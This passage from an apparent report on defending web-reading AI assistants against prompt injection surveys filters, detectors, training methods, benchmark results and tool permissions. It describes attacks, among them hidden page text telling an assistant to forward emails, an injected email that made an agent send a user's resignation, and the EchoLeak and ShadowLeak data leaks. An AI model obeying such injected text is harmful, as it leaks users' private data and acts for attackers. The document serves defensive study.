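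Guo and Wei then ran the test on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum pages. The original injections succeeded 22.7% of the time without defences and 4.3% with all three. For a set of adaptive injections, the rates were 28.9% and 5.4%. They did not test attackers who know the system's full prompt, which they leave to future work, so the rate could be higher than 5.4% for someone who has studied a particular assistant.

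Sanitising and normalising together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about 2 percentage points. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalising added 5. Guo and Wei give no separate delay for the citation rule, which should take longer whenever the model has to rewrite a sentence.

Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% were visible commands in the body of the page. Another 31% used disguised characters inside code blocks, where normalising can miss them, and in the remaining 20% the user's question resembled the injected task. Visible commands are the hardest for a cleaner to catch because they look the same as text that people are meant to read. The citation rule was the most effective single defence against them, reducing their success by 78%.

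All four models are old and fairly weak, so a current assistant should follow fewer injections than the table shows. The differences between the columns are more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages are.

### Keeping only the relevant sentences

Another approach is to keep the sentences that bear on the question and discard everything else, without trying to recognise attacks at all. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, assume that injected text usually changes the subject. Their program splits the retrieved text into sentences, merges the short ones, and turns each piece into a vector. It then looks for a set of pieces *C* with a high value of

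−½ log(1 − cos²(*q*, *C*)) − *α* Var(*C*),

where cos(*q*, *C*) is the similarity between the question and the average direction of the set. The first term is an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and it grows as the set gets closer to the question. Var(*C*) is the average squared distance between the pieces and their centre, so the second term penalises sets with stray members. The researchers set *α* to 0.4.

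The program starts by giving every piece an equal weight, then adjusts the weights in 20 small steps to raise the score. It keeps the pieces with the highest weights, five from a short text and 40 from a long one. Checking every possible set would take too long, since *n* pieces form 2ⁿ sets.

Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions with five styles of injection. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 70B answered 39% of the questions correctly and followed 70% of the injections. With MINE, it answered 92% correctly and followed 0.55%. With just the five pieces most similar to the question, it answered 84% correctly and followed 7.6%, so the variance term helps considerably. On clean passages, MINE lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.2%. The results were nearly as good when the researchers expanded the texts to about 4,000 words.

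MINE performed worse when the attacker knew the algorithm and its settings and wrote injections that stayed on topic. These attacks succeeded 4.76% of the time on short texts and 23.20% on long ones, where accuracy fell to 65%. A trained detector called INDIRECT-PIA stopped all of these attacks, but it discarded so much useful text that the model correctly answered only 6% of the short-text questions and 23% of the long-text ones.

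This method needs well-formed sentences, and Phan and colleagues warn that tables and code can produce pieces too coarse to separate an injection from the text around it. This is a problem for fan wikis, which often put the release date in a table at the side of the page. Filtering by relevance also doesn't protect against poisoning, because a false answer to the question is still relevant to it. In the *Salt Lantern* case, a relevance filter would probably keep the false date and might well discard the notice that the film is invented, because the notice doesn't mention a release.

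### Detectors

A detector is a classifier, often a small language model, that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. The application drops any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of injections the detector catches and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts it flags.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of pages for *BrowseSafe++*, each pair identical except that one page contained an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent had visited. The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a 0.8-billion-parameter detector, on part of the collection and used the rest to compare it with general models prompted to do the same job. The shares of injections caught in this table are calculated from the published accuracies and false-alarm rates, given that half of the test pages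 contained injections.

| Detector | Caught in HTML | False alarms in HTML | Caught in Markdown | False alarms in Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% | 96.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% | 97.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% | 77.6% | 3.8% |

The small detector also costs far less to run, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages against $19 or more for the frontier models. But it had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test. The researchers found candidate pages mainly by using an existing classifier and a list of suspicious patterns, so the collection probably has few injections that both would miss.

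A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues also gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the pages with injections. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. A separate detector that removes the injected text therefore protects an application better than the model's own ability to recognize it.

Detectors also do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on three benchmarks, with each detector's threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant's tools. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand full inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs' detector did best on AgentDojo, where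 it caught 82.2% of the injections, but it caught 37.7% on BIPIA.

False-alarm rates vary just as much. At its default threshold, a public detector from ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's tests, but 30% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% of those in a customer-service benchmark. PIGuard rated a message confirming a password change as almost certainly an attack. Before choosing a detector by its published score, a developer should test it on the kind of text the assistant will read.

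Most detectors process only the suspicious text, although the same sentence can be harmless in one place and an attack in another. An instruction to delete files belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news story. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, a detector with about 0.5 billion parameters that processes the user's question along with the passage. It caught 99.4% of attacks with 2.6% false alarms. Rai also built 120 pairs of passages, each pair sharing a sentence that is harmless in one passage and malicious in the other. The detector classified both passages correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's detector and 17.5% for a keyword filter.

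The question contributed little in most cases. When Rai removed it, the detector still caught 98.7% of attacks, with 3.8% false alarms. A larger concern is that one model generated both the training and the test examples, and Rai did not try adaptive attacks. The detector took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request. It caught 0.7% of 300 passages that state false facts without giving instructions. Filtering by source is a better defence against false facts.

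### Why most flagged pages can be harmless

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Suppose an assistant reads a million pages, one in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 98% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless pages. The detector will flag 980 of the 1,000 pages with injections and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flagged pages will be harmless.

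One in 1,000 is a pessimistic assumption. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of about eight pages per million in Common Crawl. At that rate, the same detector would catch seven or eight real cases per million pages and flag about 10,000 harmless pages, so roughly one flag in 1,300 would be real.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in practice. They started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that their classifier had flagged or that matched a suspicious pattern. Three models then voted on each page, and only 5.3% of the pages got enough votes to count as containing a real injection.

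The harm from a false alarm depends on what the application does next. If the application drops one fan page and the studio's page is still among the results, the user loses nothing. If it stops and asks the user, false alarms can interrupt many answers. For an answer based on 20 harmless pages, a 1% false-alarm rate means an 18% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. At BrowseSafe-Guard's 7.4% rate for Markdown, the chance is 79%.

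False alarms, however, concentrate on pages that discuss attacks or quote commands, such as the research papers and security articles that made up most of the first matches in Google's search of the web. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested this with 872 harmless texts from outside sources. Some contained security vocabulary but no instruction to override anything, and detectors still rated them as almost certain attacks. Filtering could therefore remove the best sources when someone asks an assistant to explain prompt injection.

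Fan fiction has the same problem. A character may order a ship's computer to disregard its captain, and the mock case files of the SCP Foundation often give the reader warnings and orders. A detector given only one passage of a story has little evidence that the command is dialogue.

One way to spare these pages, suggested by Murray's tool, is to remove a passage only if it both resembles an instruction to an AI system and is invisible to visitors. This rule would keep the story and the security article but remove the hidden passage on the *Salt Lantern* page. It would also keep visible injections, such as one in a comment under the story, so the model and the limits on its tools would have to stop those.

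## Can a model be trained to treat retrieved text only as information?

Once an injection has passed the filters and entered the prompt, the outcome depends on how the model responds. Developers have tried several ways to get models to use retrieved text as information without following its instructions. These methods range from simple changes to the prompt to far-reaching changes to the network itself.

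### Marking retrieved text in the prompt

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting in 2024. The application alters outside text to show its origin and describes the change in the prompt. In the lightest version, the application puts a marker before and after the text. In datamarking, it puts an unusual character between all the words, so that even a fragment from the middle of a long page is marked. The strongest version converts the text to an encoding such as Base64, which a capable model can decode but doesn't look like a command.

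Spotlighting doesn't train the model, so it relies on the model's general tendency to follow the prompt. In tests on the GPT models of the time, it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on how well the models did ordinary tasks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside hardened system prompts and a detector.

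Markers worked less well when Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tested them on Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. Delimiters lowered the attack success rate only from 24.1% to 22.4% on one set of classification tasks. Enclosing the text in random sequences raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on a set of maths problems. A model that hasn't been trained on such markers may make little use of what they show about a passage's source.

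### Training on a ranking of sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to handle conflicts between instructions. Each message has a role label, and the developer's message outranks the user's, which outranks the output of tools. The model is trained to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request that a shopping assistant answer in Spanish. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model is trained to answer as if it were not there.

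To simplify, the researchers assumed that every instruction in web results conflicts. If the *Salt Lantern* assistant found a fan's comment that contained an order to forward emails, it would be rewarded for responding with the release date and the calendar entry, as if the comment were missing.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (OpenAI, 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, the user second, and retrieved text and other tool output last. The model was trained to ignore instructions found in web results. It became more resistant to attacks, including kinds left out of the training, but it also refused some harmless requests. The ranking is now standard at OpenAI.

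A rule to ignore every instruction in a web page is too strict for some tasks, such as following a project's installation steps. A developer can relax the rule for these tasks, but the model must then judge which commands belong to the user's task, and an attacker can try to disguise an injected command as one of them.

### Separate channels and preference training

StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt. Chen, Piet and colleagues, who presented it at a security conference in 2025, reserve special tokens to mark the two parts. The application deletes any copy of those tokens from the data, so a web page can't forge the boundary. The researchers then fine-tune a model on examples in which the data sometimes contains an instruction, but the target answers respond only to the real one.

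SecAlign, also from 2025 and by an overlapping team, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let *x* be a prompt that contains an injection, *y₊* an answer to the user's request, and *y₋* an answer that follows the injection. The training lowers the loss

−log σ( *β* log [π(*y₊*|*x*) / π₀(*y₊*|*x*)] − *β* log [π(*y₋*|*x*) / π₀(*y₋*|*x*)] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when *y₊* becomes more likely or *y₋* less likely than before. StruQ trains the model only towards good answers, while SecAlign also trains it away from bad ones.

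StruQ stopped nearly all simple handwritten attacks, but attacks that a program had optimised against the model often still worked. SecAlign reduced the success rate to below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those used in training.

Both methods give the model labels as tokens in the prompt. The model must still preserve the distinction through all its layers, even when the boundary is thousands of tokens away.

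### Labels carried through the network

Provenance-Aware Transformers, which Zhang and colleagues presented in September 2026, attach a provenance label to every token. The application assigns 0 to the operator's instructions, 1 to the model's own earlier text, 2 to the user's messages and other trusted content, and 3 to untrusted outside content. The network first adds a learned vector for the label to each token's usual vector:

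*xᵢ* = *E*(*tᵢ*) + *α O*(*rᵢ*),

where *tᵢ* is the token, *rᵢ* its label, *E* and *O* the tables of token and label vectors, and *α* a learned scale.

The label then affects attention, the step in which the network decides how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. An ordinary transformer scores token *j* for token *i* from their contents alone. The modified one adds a number that depends only on the two labels:

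*aᵢⱼ* = *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d* + *B*(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*).

Here *qᵢ* and *kⱼ* are vectors the network computes from the tokens, and *d* is the number of components in each. Before the second training stage, the researchers initialize the entries of *B* to a large negative number, −*δ*, where the model's own text or the user's would draw on untrusted text, and to zero elsewhere. The network exponentiates the scores, so the penalty multiplies an untrusted token's weight by *e*^(−*δ*) before the network rescales the weights to add up to one.

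Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples, including conversations, exam questions, maths and code, so that the model learns to work with the labels. The second uses 60,200 examples, 40% of which contain an injection, and rewards the model for answering the legitimate task whether or not an injection is present.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with earlier defences on Llama 3 8B, measuring attack success rates on four sets of tests. Only one set, SEP, resembles the second-stage training data.

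| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training data, no change to the network | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows have similar results on SEP but differ on unfamiliar tests, especially with other base models. On PI-Attack, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time against Mistral 7B with ordinary training and 0.03% of the time against the modified network. DataSentinel has only 178 examples, so differences there come from a few cases. Setting *B* to zero in the finished Llama model raised the attack success rate to between 68% and 90%, which shows that most of the protection comes from the attention penalty.

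That penalty is a problem for RAG, because it suppresses everything labelled untrusted, including facts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. In their training data and in SEP, they avoided the problem by labelling only the injected instruction as untrusted and the text around it as trusted. Developers of a real application don't know in advance which sentence is the injection. If they label the whole fan page 3, the model may be unable to use the cast list, and if they label it 2, the model treats the injection the same way as the user's own words.

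Because the near-zero rates were measured with perfect labels, they don't show that the network can read a mixed page safely. The modified version of Llama 3 8B did about as well as the original on general requests, but those requests gave it no untrusted documents to use. The researchers suggest separate labels for trusted and untrusted documents, which would help an application that can tell a wiki article from the comments below it.

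### Training on reasoning traces

*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, October 2026) trains a model to keep to sound reasoning when it reads false or hostile text, without changing the network's architecture. The training uses school maths problems because they have known answers. The model first solves a problem undisturbed. It then answers again after receiving a malicious text, which the training program can present as a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another agent.

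The reward applies only to the second answer:

*r* = 0.25 *r*(answer) + 0.25 *r*(steps) + 0.20 *r*(anchors) + 0.20 *r*(revision) + 0.10 *r*(length).

The first two terms reward a correct answer and valid steps. The anchor term rewards reasoning that still supports the main statements from the first attempt. The revision term rewards the model for keeping a right answer when the evidence against it is invalid and for correcting a wrong one when the evidence is valid. Without this term, the model could score well by ignoring every document. The last term penalises padding.

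A second part of the training compares the two reasoning traces directly. At position *t* of an important passage in the first trace, let *p⁰* be the model's probabilities for the next token before the attack, *pᶜ* its probabilities afterwards, and *z⁰* the token it originally wrote. The training adds the loss

*α* KL(*p⁰* ‖ *pᶜ*) − (1 − *α*) log *pᶜ*(*z⁰*),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *α* weights the two terms. The loss applies only if the first answer was right and the injected evidence is invalid, so the model has no reason to defend its mistakes.

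Mishra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model. Before training, attacks in retrieved documents succeeded 65.5% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers lowered this to 21.3%, the full reward to 13.8%, and the trace loss to 6.1% (10 of 164 cases). Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 80%.

Failure rates depended heavily on the format of the attack. Models trained only on malicious follow-up messages failed in 18% of cases when the attack came as such a message, and in 53% when the same text came in a retrieved document. The model trained on documents also had trouble with other formats, failing in about 26% of cases with tool outputs and messages from other agents. A developer should therefore test a model with web text in the form that the application uses.

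Unlike Provenance-Aware Transformers, TRACER handles documents that contain both useful evidence and an injection, such as a fan page with a good cast list and a hostile comment. On these documents, the attack turned a right answer wrong in 13.8% of cases with TRACER, compared with 58.1% for the original model.

Mishra and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever a right answer becomes wrong, even if the model didn't obey a command. One of their three kinds of attack presents a false answer as verified, which resembles poisoning more than injection. Training cut the success rate of those attacks from 54.5% to 3.4%. But a model can check a maths answer by working it out again, which it can't do for a film's release date, so the result gives no reason to expect that a model trained this way would reject the 6 November date.

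### AgentDojo and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests more directly whether a model would send an email for an attacker, which maths problems also don't show. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel service and a bank, with 97 tasks such as paying a bill. The injections are in the data that the tools return, and each has its own goal, such as sending money to another account. Combining the tasks with the goals gives 629 test cases.

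After each case, a program checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The benchmark measures usefulness as well as safety, which matters because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. Researchers can add new attacks, but a defence tested only against the existing ones can look stronger than it is.

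An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to eight published defences for AI agents and broke all eight, with success rates above 50%. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, described adaptive attacks that broke 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models' weights and reached success rates of up to 70%.

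An attacker usually can't inspect a commercial model's weights, so these rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast. But anyone can open an account with a popular assistant and try one page after another. The results for the two newest methods also call for caution, because the people who built each defence chose the attacks used to test it, and outsiders often find attacks that the designers missed. Zhang and colleagues ran two optimised attacks with full knowledge of their model, and both succeeded less than 2% of the time. Mishra and colleagues found that attacks written with TRACER in mind succeeded 23.8% of the time, against 70% for the untrained model.

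### Results for commercial models

AI companies now use adaptive attackers in their own training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one built for Atlas, the company's browser with a built-in agent. A language model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would reason and act on it. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection several times before finalizing it, and reinforcement learning rewards the versions that work. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the successful injections.

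One attack it found was an email that sat in a user's inbox until the user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent then read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

People also still find attacks that work. In a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made more than 240,000 attempts on AI agents, and over 8,000 (about 3%) succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it made the agent carry out a harmful action and met other conditions, such as hiding this from the user.

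The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect injections that can be used to compare companies. These results show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. They come from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
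| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own models did best, but the benchmark belongs to another company.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones in October, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks still succeeded. The indirect figures are the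 relevant ones for an assistant that reads web pages. As TechRepublic points out, these percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

Results for Google's models are older, so they are weak evidence about current Gemini models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a November 2025 Gray Swan test, very strong attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 at rates as high as 92%.

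The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, all 200 prompt injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Opus 4.8 in coding tests succeeded on 7.03% of attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The older model's rate was zero, but the increase may reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model. Opus 4.8 did much worse in a browser, where professional testers attacked it in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training.

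### Why a small rate still matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.2%, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5, the chance is 18% over 100 attempts and 86% over 1,000.

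Attempts in practice aren't independent. In the earlier Gray Swan test, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5. From that rate, the formula predicts a success within 10 attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because an average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per attempt in half of all situations and no chance in the rest. The average is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only 43% of the time, because attempts in the other half never succeed. However, an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts.

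An attacker on the web can reach many people with one page, without repeated attempts against any one of them. If 100,000 assistants read the page and 0.2% are expected to obey it, we should expect the attack to succeed about 200 times, whether or not the attempts are independent. This estimate assumes the injection is as effective as those in the benchmark, but most injections on the web today are much cruder.

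Injections are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million in Common Crawl. At that rate, an assistant that reads 20 pages per answer would encounter one roughly once every 6,250 answers. If it followed 0.2% of them, it would follow an injection about once every three million answers. An attacker who gets a page to the top of the results for a popular question would succeed far more often.

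### Is trained resistance enough?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, and Opus 5 did better a month later. If a model obeys almost no injections and few pages contain one, an assistant that only answers questions will probably mislead its users far more often through false statements than through injected commands.

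With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, based on a common rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Attackers choose their own scenarios, so this limit holds only if the ones tested are typical of what attackers will try.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects attackers to keep adapting and says the nature of the problem makes guarantees difficult. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes security researchers, including Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security. He argues that automated attack-hunting can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, which is that nobody has set clear limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions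 they should follow.

Results since then have weakened the claim that models are easy to fool, but not the argument about guarantees. Tests cover only the texts somebody tried, so they can't guarantee how a model will respond to every text an attacker might write. Training changes how likely a model is to obey injected instructions, but nobody can yet inspect a trained model and prove that no web page will ever make it send an email. Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for attacks by an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS calls a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

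How much this matters depends on what the assistant can do. If the *Salt Lantern* assistant could only write answers, obeying an injection would at worst produce a bad answer, and an injection success rate well below 1% might be acceptable. If it could also access email, one successful injection could expose years of private messages, and improving the model later would not undo the exposure. An assistant with that access also needs limits outside the model that hold even when the training fails.

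## What can tool permissions prevent once a model has been deceived?

Suppose the *Salt Lantern* assistant has read the hidden passage on the fan page and is now trying to send the user's emails to a stranger. The model can only request a tool call, which the application checks against its tool permissions before running it. These permissions are rules about which actions may run and with what data. They hold even if the page has completely deceived the model, because they don't rely on the model's judgement.

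OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so the employer gives staff rules and also uses software to limit how much each worker can refund. OpenAI wants agents to have similar limits because it expects some manipulation to work. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email disguised as routine office business, and it worked 50% of the time in a test on ChatGPT. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

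OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where to place limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the model reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a developer can list the sources and sinks, look for every path between them, and block each path or add a check to it.

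In the film case, the sources are the web pages and any email from a stranger in the user's inbox. The email and calendar tools are obvious sinks, but fetching a web page is also one, because the address the assistant requests can contain private data.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The film assistant has all three. This kind of theft fails if an agent lacks any one of them, because there is then no private data to steal, no way for the attacker to reach the model, or no way to send the data out.

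People can assemble this combination without noticing. Someone might connect an assistant to web search and add email months later, because each tool seems harmless on its own. Email access alone can supply all three capabilities, since an inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the same account can send mail. Willison points out that a vendor can fix its own product but can't protect users who combine tools from different makers.

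When Willison wrote this in June 2025, he thought a model would very probably obey an instruction on a page it was summarising. The best current models rarely obey such instructions, but his argument is about what happens when one does.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

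- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web and has access to the user's personal details. It must ask before it books anything, and it can't visit web addresses it has put together itself. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but only in a browser not logged in to the user's accounts. An internal coding agent can change a company's live systems, but it reads only material from known authors.

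Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a file. Even without email, the film assistant would read web pages, have access to a private calendar and be able to write to it, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't add an entry unsupervised.

An agent can change its combination of properties partway through a session. In one of Meta's examples, an agent browses the web first, then loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. The agent can't switch back, because the web text is still in the model's input and could still be influencing it.

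Meta says the rule targets the most severe consequences. It doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answer, and it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### EchoLeak

Developers can overlook a sink because it doesn't look like a tool. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how data could still leak.

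An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, the system could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Copilot then wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included confidential data. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider's server.

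Microsoft had an injection detector, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which images could load. The researchers got past all three. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it, and knew of no attack on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

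EchoLeak was unusual because it needed no click, but data had leaked from other assistants in similar ways. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He says vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave, which didn't require making the model immune to injections.

Another flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request carrying the data came from the research agent's servers, not from the user's computer. An employer who monitored staff computers for leaks might not have detected one. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

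### Checking a link before the agent opens it

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a defence against leaks through web addresses and explains why the simplest option, letting agents open only well-known sites, isn't enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, which can teach people to click through them without thinking.

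OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate crawler, which has no access to conversations or accounts, records addresses it finds on the public web. Before the agent automatically fetches an address, the application looks for it in that record. If the address is there, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data. An address that the agent has just built from somebody's email, following an injected instruction, should not be there. If the address is missing, the application either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

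In March, OpenAI described a related protection called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. The application shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies this to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses.

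OpenAI says its link check is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address. It says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, contains no harmful instructions, or won't try to manipulate the user. The fan page about *The Salt Lantern* is public and has probably been in search indexes for months, so it would pass the check.

### Fewer tools, with narrower powers

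Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) lists it among the established foundations of permission systems, along with failing closed, which means refusing an action when something goes wrong with the check.

A sensible default for an assistant that answers questions is read-only access to the public web. The film request needs one more tool, which creates a calendar entry. That tool doesn't need permission to read, change or delete existing entries. It also doesn't need a guest field, which would give an attacker another way to get data out, since a calendar invitation sends its text to everyone on the guest list.

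An application can choose the tools for each request. A defence called Tool Filter has the model select the tools the user's task needs at the start, then removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). With GPT-4o, successful injections fell from 152 to 20.

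Tool Filter can't prevent an attack that uses the same tool as the user's task. If someone asks the assistant to email the release date to a friend, the email tool has to stay available, and a deceived model could use it to write to someone else. Preventing that requires control over the tool's inputs as well as over which tools the model can use.

### One model to read and another to plan

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The application stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model refers to the answer by that label.

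In the film case, the privileged model would request the release date, and the quarantined model would read the three pages and return a date. The application might store the result as "$date", and the privileged model would then request a calendar entry for "$date" without seeing its value. Even if the hidden passage completely deceived the quarantined model, it could not cause an email to be sent.

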